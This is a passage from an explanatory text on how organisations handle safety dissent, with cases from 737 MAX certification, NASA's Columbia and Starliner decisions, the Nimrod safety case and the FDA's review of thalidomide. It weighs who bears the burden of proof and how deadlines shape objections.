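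The reform cost about $1,300 a plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Back-checks would also be harder to apply to risks that can't be measured directly, such as the chance that a rocket joint will fail. A second team can check a pollution reading by sampling the waste water again ten days later. To catch an assessor who slanted an estimate of joint failure, the team would have to examine the reasoning and the test data, and two honest checkers might disagree.

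### Risk officers inside banks

Companies do most of their risk assessment internally, with staff they choose and pay. They can still decide how senior those staff are and whom they answer to. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior, well-paid executive and the board's risk committee met often.

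During the 2007–08 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better operating results and share returns, and lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

In an earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies. They controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each company with itself over time, so a bank's long-standing caution alone could not explain the result.

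That comparison doesn't rule out every other explanation. Suppose a board becomes worried about the housing market, promotes its risk officer and sells its riskiest loans in the same year. The index rises and risk falls, but the board's worry caused both. Risk can also affect the index, because a bank that has just lost money may hire a stronger risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods meant to handle this kind of feedback, but those methods rely on assumptions about timing that cannot be fully tested with the data. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but nobody assigned strong risk officers to banks that way.

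The index also measures the officers' standing, not whether their objections were acted on. A powerful risk officer might stop bad trades, traders might stop proposing them, or the board might be what reduces the risk. The study is good evidence that banks with strong risk officers are safer, but weaker evidence that appointing one makes a bank safer.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of the product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on this practice. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that designs comply with its rules, but Boeing pays them.

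This arrangement was in place when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account of the decisions behind the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records, and its language is often accusatory. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules.

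The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings. On the Indonesian flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

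Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem as much like the older 737 as possible, because airlines could then move their pilots to it without expensive simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines cut the price by at least $1 million an aircraft if that training was necessary. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate of speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing had already fitted it to the 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because it could have jeopardized the goal of avoiding simulator training.

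In June of that year, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the FAA about it.

Other warnings also stayed inside Boeing:

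- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off wrongly. Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still relying on one sensor.
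- In 2016 an authorised representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what false sensor data would do. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

The last two warnings closely match what happened on the two flights. Specialists saw the hazard at least two years before the first crash and raised it with colleagues. Their warnings failed partly because they were both Boeing engineers and FAA representatives. They could have taken the problem to the regulator, but they could also discuss it internally and accept the company's answer. Not every failure to tell the FAA broke a rule, and Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result.

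In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed the people who were doing the certifying. The results suggest why a representative might hesitate. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The figures don't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer.

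The FAA's own staff were not always a reliable check either. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. On the 787, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over lightning protection. Moving all the work from Boeing to the FAA would therefore have helped only if the FAA's managers had listened to their engineers.

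The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the plane. In December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer. A supervisor who interferes with that employee's work can face a civil penalty. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

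The Act required an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order of lay-offs. In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue some of the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. The FAA and Boeing were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. Congress's reforms changed who approves the representatives and gave them some protection, but Boeing still pays them, much as plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors.

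### Why it can help to depend on a sceptic

Boeing's managers needed their representatives' agreement and usually got it. A different kind of dependence can make a decision-maker take evidence more seriously. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005; published as a journal article in 2009) gives a formal model of it. A decision-maker sees evidence about which of two projects is better and picks one. An implementer, who does not see the evidence, has to carry out the chosen project. Each has a favourite project, and success requires both a good choice and good work.

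A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The director of the drone company can launch now or wait for new battery packs. Before any test, each choice is equally likely to be the right one. A test identifies the right choice 70% of the time. The director sees the test result, but the head of operations sees only the director's decision.

The director values a successful launch at 1 and a successful wait at 0.5, because she would rather launch. The head of operations also values success at 1 for his favourite plan and 0.5 for the other. The chance that he does the work well is his belief that the plan is right multiplied by the value he puts on it. The director therefore compares, for each plan:

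chance that it is right × chance that he does the work well × its value to her

Suppose the test says to wait.

1. If the head of operations also prefers to launch, he expects her to launch whatever the test says. A launch order tells him nothing, so he gives it a 50% chance of being right and does the work well with probability 0.5. Launching is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 to the director.
2. If she waited instead, he would guess that the test had favoured waiting. He would believe in the plan at 0.7 but care about it only half as much, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.12. She launches against the evidence.
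3. If the head of operations prefers to wait, he will work well on a wait with probability 0.7, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Launching is worth only 0.3 × 0.35 × 1, or about 0.11. She waits.

By the same calculation, she launches when the test favours it, even with the sceptic. So she follows the test when working with the sceptic, and the company succeeds about 37% of the time, compared with 25% when she works with a like-minded colleague and always launches.

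The sceptic also has more reason to trust her. He knows that she can't ignore the test, so he can infer from an order to launch that the test favoured it. He does the work well with probability 0.35, compared with 0.25 if the order were uninformative. But a like-minded colleague would do it well with probability 0.5 even then. Disagreement therefore reduces enthusiasm in the organisation, and is worthwhile only if the evidence improves the decision enough to make up for that. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* finds that dissent can be best when information is useful and uncertainty is high. If the drone test were right 95% of the time, the director would follow it with either colleague, so choosing the sceptic would not improve her decision.

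The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the decision-maker knows more than the implementer. The reverse is true in most safety disputes. Boisjoly, for example, knew more about O-rings than the managers who overruled him. Resisting a decision by working half-heartedly is also dangerous when the work is aircraft maintenance. The model's useful point for safety is that a decision-maker has a reason to look at the evidence when she needs something from someone who doesn't already share her goal. Marshall needed Thiokol's approval to launch Challenger, but Thiokol's managers wanted to keep their customer happy, so Marshall could get the approval without answering the engineers' arguments.

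### When the outsiders know too little

Regulators have good reason to delegate risk assessment to an aircraft's designers, who usually understand it best. An outsider may miss the real hazard or delay a sound design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had to deal with this problem at NASA, where many safety staff were formally separate from the shuttle programme but could do little to challenge it.

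In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers turned them down. Boeing engineers in Houston estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model covered. This was the group's first mission without guidance from a more experienced team in California. No safety official stepped in, and those on the relevant teams said little. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died.

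After Challenger, NASA had tried to create independent safety staff by setting up a safety office at headquarters. But the safety offices at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported this in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA did not adopt. By 2003 the shuttle programme was "buying" safety services from the centres, so the programme's budget determined how much safety work was done. One official in Houston held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He organised the safety review before each launch for headquarters while also advising the programme on safety, so he had to give an independent view of his own work.

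Staff in this position also lacked the means to do their own analysis, a problem that formal independence would not have fixed. The board described their choice as either rubber-stamping the programme's conclusions or arguing in a meeting against people who almost always had more information.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, an engineering body outside the programme's budget and schedule that owns the technical requirements and any waiver of them. Under the recommendation, headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would:

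- set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them;
- run the system for reporting hazards and analyse risks across the whole shuttle;
- decide what counted as an anomaly;
- verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, gave the reason to the journalist Graham Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Before Challenger, Mulloy had waived the launch constraint on his own project's hardware, and Marshall had stopped logging burned O-rings as anomalies. A technical authority would have made both decisions instead of Marshall. By 2003 NASA was tracking 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

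The board proposed to solve the problem of ignorance by giving the independent body enough engineers. One of its models was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks rockets for the US Air Force. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it followed a rocket from the first design requirements to the post-flight analysis. Another was Naval Reactors, the body responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, where the technical authority is itself responsible for safety rather than leaving it to a separate office that oversees the engineers. Military test offices and the outside evaluators who now work inside some AI companies, both discussed later, also need both independence and detailed knowledge.

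The evidence for these models is encouraging but inconclusive. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the Aerospace Corporation had checked and 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups may have differed in rockets, budgets and experience. The Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but the board had sought out organisations with good records and did not examine any with a similar structure that had failed. The Navy also began its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, only after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, so the memory of that loss may explain some of its discipline.

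A task force had proposed a simpler arrangement in 2002, in which NASA, the main contractor and an independent safety body would each hold one of three "keys" to a launch. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop preparations. A last-minute veto is hard to use because the rocket is already on the pad and everyone is waiting for the launch. Specialists who own the requirements can object earlier, when a redesign is cheaper and fewer people have staked their reputations on the launch date.

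NASA's history suggests three ways such an authority could weaken without being abolished. It could come to depend on the programme's money, as the centres' safety offices did. It could also lose its experts. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, and experienced engineers moved to other jobs. The programme later cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. An outside panel concluded at the time that the change had created no unacceptable risk, but three years later another team warned that cost-cutting was weakening the shuttle's risk management. Finally, the authority's staff could grow too close to the people they check. The board feared this would happen at the Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors worked within the division that prepared the shuttles.

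After the Columbia accident, NASA gave technical authority to the office of the chief engineer. SpaceRef, a space news site, reported that the task group reviewing NASA's preparations to fly again had concluded that this met the intent of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, because it took technical requirements out of the programme's direct control. But the post of chief engineer was not guaranteed to last, since NASA had abolished it in 1986 while setting up the safety office that was supposed to prevent another Challenger accident. The board had also asked NASA to report to Congress every year on the new arrangements, which would at least make it harder to dismantle them quietly.

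## Which side has to prove its case

When nobody can tell whether hardware meets the requirements, even a technical authority that owns those requirements needs a rule for which side must prove its case. In Thiokol's caucus the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who objected to launching.

### The same test results, two decisions

The rule matters most when there is little data. Suppose the drone company fits new battery packs and will accept a risk of one failure per 100 cold-weather flights. The director and the engineer agree on a common statistical standard. A side has proved its claim only if results at least as favourable to that side would occur less than 5% of the time if the risk were exactly 1%.

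| Test result | If the director must prove the risk is below 1% | If the engineer must prove it is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 flights, no failures | Grounded | Flies |
| 20 flights, 1 failure | Grounded | Flies |
| 20 flights, 2 failures | Grounded | Grounded |
| 1,000 flights, 4 failures | Flies | Flies |
| 1,000 flights, 16 failures | Grounded | Grounded |

A pack that fails on one flight in ten would still get through 20 flights without a failure about 12% of the time, so 20 clean flights don't prove the director's claim. She would need 299. A single failure in 20 flights wouldn't prove the engineer's case either, because there would be at least one failure about 18% of the time even if the risk were exactly at the limit. With no failures or one, whoever has the burden of proof loses. After 1,000 flights, the burden of proof no longer matters in most cases, although the two rules still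 disagree if there are between 5 and 15 failures.

### Starliner's thrusters

A new crewed spacecraft never has a record of 299 flights. Boeing's Starliner had flown only twice, both times without a crew, before it carried astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. NASA had hired Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to build separate spacecraft, so that it would still have one if it had to ground the other. The contracts were fixed-price, and NASA was buying a transport service rather than a vehicle. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried astronauts since 2020.

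The small thrusters that steer Starliner and hold it steady gave trouble on both of its uncrewed flights, according to *Message from Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026), a letter to staff from the head of NASA. In December 2019 a timing error made the craft fire its thrusters far too much. Ten of them dropped out, and the craft never reached the space station. In May 2022 it reached the station, but three rear thrusters failed. According to the letter, the investigations often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted the fault as an unexplained anomaly, and in some cases they got even the immediate cause wrong.

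In February 2026, NASA published a 312-page report on the crewed Starliner flight. According to The Space Review's detailed account of the report, *We failed them* (2026), tests before the 2019 flight had already indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem, and the investigators concluded that the decision mischaracterised how severe it was. NASA also required the propulsion system to be able to survive two faults during the burn that brings the craft home, but it was discovered only shortly before launch that the system could not. That flaw dated from early in the design, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026).

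Finding a root cause takes time, which the programme never seemed to have. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the official launch date was less than six months away. Isaacman counted more than 30 scheduled launch attempts. The investigators found that always being close to launch had exhausted staff and limited the work they could do to reduce risk.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a stay of eight to 14 days at the space station. As they approached the station the next day, five thrusters failed and they temporarily lost full control of the spacecraft. Ground controllers got four of the five working again, and Starliner docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in it.

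### A summer of argument

Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, the office that managed Boeing's contract, signalled that they expected to bring the crew back on Starliner. Other parts of NASA disagreed. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's outside safety panel, described the disagreement at a public meeting (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). He said many staff thought their job was to prove that Starliner was safe for the crew. He thought NASA should have ruled Starliner out, and planned on another spacecraft, until someone could show that the failures would not recur on the way down.

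Both approaches require proof of safety, but they differ in what happens while that proof is missing. Under the approach Precourt criticised, Starliner remained the plan, so an inconclusive test led to another test. Under the one Precourt preferred, the astronauts would have stayed booked on a different craft after an inconclusive test.

NASA's investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt that NASA had to prove Starliner unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Some thought that leaders at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program were lobbying when they presented data, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Managers published no agenda for the mission meetings, so people went to all of them in case the decision came up. Some questions were called "too detailed" or "out of scope", according to Compliance Podcast Network's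 *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*. Interviewees also recalled yelling, although Steve Stich, who ran the Commercial Crew Program, had told reporters in September 2024 that the debate was a "tense technical discussion" and not a shouting match.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) initially took nearly the opposite view, praising NASA for presuming risk, demanding proof of safety and not making dissenters prove their case. Panel members had sat in on the formal readiness reviews, where that may well have been true, while the investigators were asking about weeks of working meetings. The investigators' interviewees already knew how the flight had ended, and *We failed them* does not give the number who felt the burden of proof was on them. Still, by December 2025 the panel itself was criticising how NASA had handled the summer, and the investigators' account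 is more convincing about the day-to-day argument.

### Why the objectors prevailed

On 24 August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (2024) lists the offices NASA polled that day, including the Commercial Crew Program, the space station programme, four field centres and the separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. All of them voted for an empty return. NASA (2024) said in its announcement that the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Disagreement among the experts therefore counted against flying the crew, at least in the final review.

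The objectors also had time and test results. While the crew was safe on the station, engineers spent weeks firing a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat made a Teflon part swell and block the flow of propellant. They still couldn't predict how much firing on the way home would cause the swelling. Ken Bowersox, the official in charge of space operations, hoped until the last week for an answer. The safety panel judged that the risk stayed uncomfortably high because nobody could quantify it. In 1986 Boisjoly could not quantify the danger from cold either, but NASA launched the shuttle.

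The panel called SpaceX's Dragon capsule a "critical advantage". The station could house two extra people for a few months, Starliner could land without a crew, and the crew had finished the parts of the test that needed them aboard. NASA took two astronauts off the next Dragon flight to make room for the Starliner crew.

With an alternative like this, an objector has less to prove. Waiting is worthwhile when the probability of disaster, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm done by waiting. If waiting does a hundredth as much harm as the disaster would, any risk above 1% justifies it. If waiting does a thousandth as much, any risk above 0.1% does. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to be far surer that Starliner was dangerous before leaving two people in orbit with no other way home arranged.

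Before the launch, NASA's wish for a second provider had worked against the objectors, even though the agency already had Dragon to take people to the station and did not need Starliner that June. Isaacman wrote that witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The investigators named this culture as one of three root causes, along with NASA's hands-off contract and Boeing's weak systems engineering. NASA accepted the thruster risk in June and refused it in August. Dragon's availability cannot fully explain the change, because by August five thrusters had failed with people aboard.

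Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September. On the way down, a thruster of a different design failed in the crew capsule, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. If that one had also failed, any crew would have died. The safety panel could not work out how the requirement for more backup there had been waived, apparently without flight or test data to justify it. Wilmore and Williams would have survived the trip. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Stich as saying he still thought the decision was right, because the team had not been confident in the thrusters. One safe landing is weak evidence that he was wrong, for the same reason that 20 clean drone flights are weak evidence of safety.

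### When a near miss looks like a success

By the time NASA put a crew on Starliner, the spacecraft had flown twice and landed both times, but it had also lost thrusters on both flights. People could describe that record by its landings or by its thruster failures. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, researchers at Georgetown University, tested which description people tend to go by. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argue that managers treat near misses as successes and therefore feel safer after them.

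In one study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the ending varied: the mission succeeded, luck saved it from a fault that nearly ruined it, or it failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure. Since the decisions were the same, participants were rewarding the manager for luck.

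Next, participants drove an imaginary rover on Mars. They learned that a severe dust storm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking a wheel. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. The extra paragraph made its readers more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

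A clean record is sometimes a good reason to lower an estimate. If the 40% had been a guess, several undamaged trips would have suggested it was too high. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and found that people kept the same probability but felt it was less dangerous. Even with a true 40% risk, a rover would get through three storms in a row about one time in five. A larger limitation is that nobody in the game could be hurt or fired, so the gap may be a different size in a real launch.

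How people interpret a near miss affects how much risk they take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied households and a cruise threatened by hurricanes, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes some evidence from real projects, a study of faults on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. It found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. The study compared periods and did not assign leaders at random, so other changes at NASA might explain part of the result.

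An official label can settle how people interpret an event. NASA called Starliner's 2019 flight a "high-visibility close call", which started a formal investigation. It applied no such label to the June 2024 flight at the time, although the crew had lost control near the station. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that decision. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, and attributes the delay to ambiguous rules. Precourt's panel found that the lack of a label had left people unsure all summer who was responsible for the risk. An early declaration would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office.

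### The safety case

In some industries, the law puts the burden of proof on the operator. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who ran the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and British regulations of 1992 required it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear and major chemical sites already had to produce something similar. Until then, offshore operators mostly had to follow detailed rules, and an operator could obey every rule and still overlook a danger the rule-writers had not thought of.

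A safety case breaks a claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The drone company might claim that its drones are safe enough to fly over the town in winter. That would rest on three smaller claims: that the packs work down to −10 °C, supported by cold-chamber results; that a parachute opens if a pack fails, supported by drop tests; and that staff will stop flights in colder weather, supported by training records.

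This means the engineer no longer has to show that a drone will fall. She can point out that the company tested the parachute only in still air, and the company must then supply the missing evidence or not fly. But this works only if the reviewer understands the safety case and can reject it. An operator that starts by assuming its drone is safe can also collect evidence for that and not look for evidence against it. AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their models, which a later section discusses.

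### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

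The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard around the hot pipe. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He had the advantage of knowing where the fire started, but the safety case was meant to find places where fuel could meet a hot pipe.

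The main reason he gave was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The authors were supposed to prove that the aircraft was safe, but they already believed it was, so they saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, and far more than NASA had for Starliner, but much of it predated later design changes and so could not test them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary of the review, traces the loss to design flaws introduced by changes in 1969, 1979 and 1989. In *Piper 25*, a 2013 speech to the offshore industry, Haddon-Cave added that the RAF had been using the ageing Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s and had kept postponing their retirement. An engineer who counted only the safe landings would also have missed earlier incidents that could have served as warnings.

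Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases". The new name would make it clearer to the people writing them that they should look for risks, though it would not have made anyone look behind the Nimrod's panels. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he listed faults of the military version, including excessive length, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and "prior assumptions of safety". Cullen had made a similar point in a later inquiry into a rail crash. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him describing safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

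### When it is fair to ask for numbers

Decision-makers have good reasons to ask an objector for figures. Almost every new technology worries somebody, and a manager who stopped for every worry would never launch one. Trying to quantify a danger can also strengthen a warning, as plotting the launch temperatures would have strengthened the one from Thiokol's engineers.

Demanding proof from an objector is unfair when the objector has no means of producing it. An engineer can't produce a failure rate overnight or without a test budget, and the person asking for it often controls both the schedule and the money. It is also unfair to demand proof from only one side. NASA waived the backup requirement for Starliner's capsule thrusters, apparently without the data to support the waiver, while some of the people who doubted the craft felt that the burden of proof was on them.

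The best guide to whether a request for a number is fair is whether the technology goes ahead while the number is missing. In 1960 an American drug reviewer could keep asking the company that wanted to sell thalidomide for better evidence, because the drug stayed off the market until she was satisfied. The company had the money to run the studies and a reason to run them quickly. When the technology goes ahead anyway, the same request can amount to a polite refusal to act on the warning. Objectors should then at least be able to make their case with other evidence, such as a known mechanism, a pattern in past faults, or a test that would settle the matter. Starliner's objectors had no failure rate, but they had a swollen Teflon part and thruster failures on all three flights.

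Requiring full proof of safety would keep every new crewed spacecraft on the ground, because none can have a record of carrying people before it first carries them. For Starliner, NASA chose to gather more evidence at lower risk. The next flight will carry only cargo, and Isaacman wrote that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes. In June 2026, the cargo flight could still have been up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

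## How fast the decision is made

The people who doubted Starliner had eleven weeks between its docking and NASA's decision, which left time for tests. Thiokol's engineers had one evening.

### Three kinds of speed

People call a decision fast for different reasons, and each reason affects a specialist's objection differently. Suppose the drone company's battery engineer needs six weeks of cold-chamber testing to find out how often the new packs fail.

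**A fixed deadline** sets the day of the decision in advance. If flights begin on 1 November, a specialist can finish a test she asks for in August, but not one she asks for in October. The deadline therefore mostly affects late objections, which may be better informed because the hardware is nearly finished by then. A date that keeps slipping can be worse, as with Starliner, whose launch always seemed too close for anyone to start long work.

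Short notice means there is little time between the warning and the decision, however long the overall schedule is. If a frost forecast arrives the evening before a flight, nobody has time to run a test. The director has to decide based on what people already know, and whoever has the burden of proof will probably lose. The best protection is a rule the company has already agreed on, such as a minimum temperature, because a manager can apply it in minutes.

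**Frequent new versions** cause a different problem. If the company redesigns the pack every month, a six-week test of September's pack ends after October's pack has replaced it. The director can then truthfully reply that the company no longer uses the pack the engineer tested. Her evidence is always about the previous version, so her warning can have no effect even though nobody has overruled her. Frequent versions also give her more chances, since a fix that misses October can go into November's pack. It matters a great deal whether the company carries her objection over to the new pack or makes her start again. AI companies now release models fast enough to cause this problem in practice, as a later section describes.

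Most of the measured evidence concerns fixed deadlines, and it comes from drug regulators, who record the date of every approval.

### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a sedative called thalidomide. The drug was already popular in Europe, where doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. According to a history by the FDA, a 1938 law allowed applications to take effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

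The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Warsh (2018), a historian, points out that she belonged to a team that applied new professional standards, although popular accounts show her standing alone against the company. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), the others were the chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama, who worked in different departments. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* lists the faults each of them found. Geismar found errors in the translations of German documents. Oyama thought the animal studies were a poor guide to the danger for people, because animals absorb little thalidomide. Kelsey judged the clinical studies too incomplete to support the company's claims.

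None of this showed that thalidomide was dangerous, but the FDA didn't need to show that to delay a decision. If it told a company that its application was incomplete, the 60 days started again. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts that Kelsey sent Merrell such a letter on 10 November 1960, when her time had almost run out. According to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), the 60 days restarted several times because she kept asking for evidence.

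Merrell had five tons of the drug waiting in American warehouses. Joseph Murray, the executive who dealt with the FDA, pressed Kelsey with calls, letters and visits, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The company regarded approval as a formality because the drug was already on sale elsewhere, and West Germans were taking a million doses a day. This reasoning was much like the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

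The delay allowed more evidence to emerge. Kelsey learned from the medical literature that some European users had suffered nerve damage, and she put off the decision again. The German manufacturer did not withdraw thalidomide until November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe limb malformations in babies. Merrell dropped its American application the following March. When Kelsey first objected, she saw that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, but she did not foresee the main harm. She could delay the decision by writing a letter. Boisjoly also had a justified doubt and too little data, but he had no comparable way to delay the launch.

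Her power covered sales but not trials, and Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical investigation. Some of their patients had babies who were harmed by the drug. The rule also relied on a reviewer noticing the problem and writing in time, every time. An overworked reviewer could have let the drug through by missing a deadline.

Congress removed that weakness in October 1962. Since then the FDA has had to approve a drug before a company can sell it. The law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, to get consent from people in trials and to report side effects. Thirty years later Congress added a different kind of deadline.

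| Rules | Time for review | What happens if the FDA has not decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 1938 | 60 days, restarted if the application is incomplete | The company may sell the drug |
| From 1962 | 180 days, or as long as the review requires | The drug stays off the market |
| From 1992 | A target of 6 months for priority drugs, and of 12 (later 10) for others | The drug stays off the market, but the FDA may lose funding if it misses too many targets |

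### Approvals just before the deadline

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to review nine in ten drugs on time. A late decision now put the agency's budget at risk, whereas in 1960 it could have allowed an unreviewed drug to go on sale.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and found that the timing of reviewers' decisions changed sharply under the new rules. Among priority drugs still under review, the monthly approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

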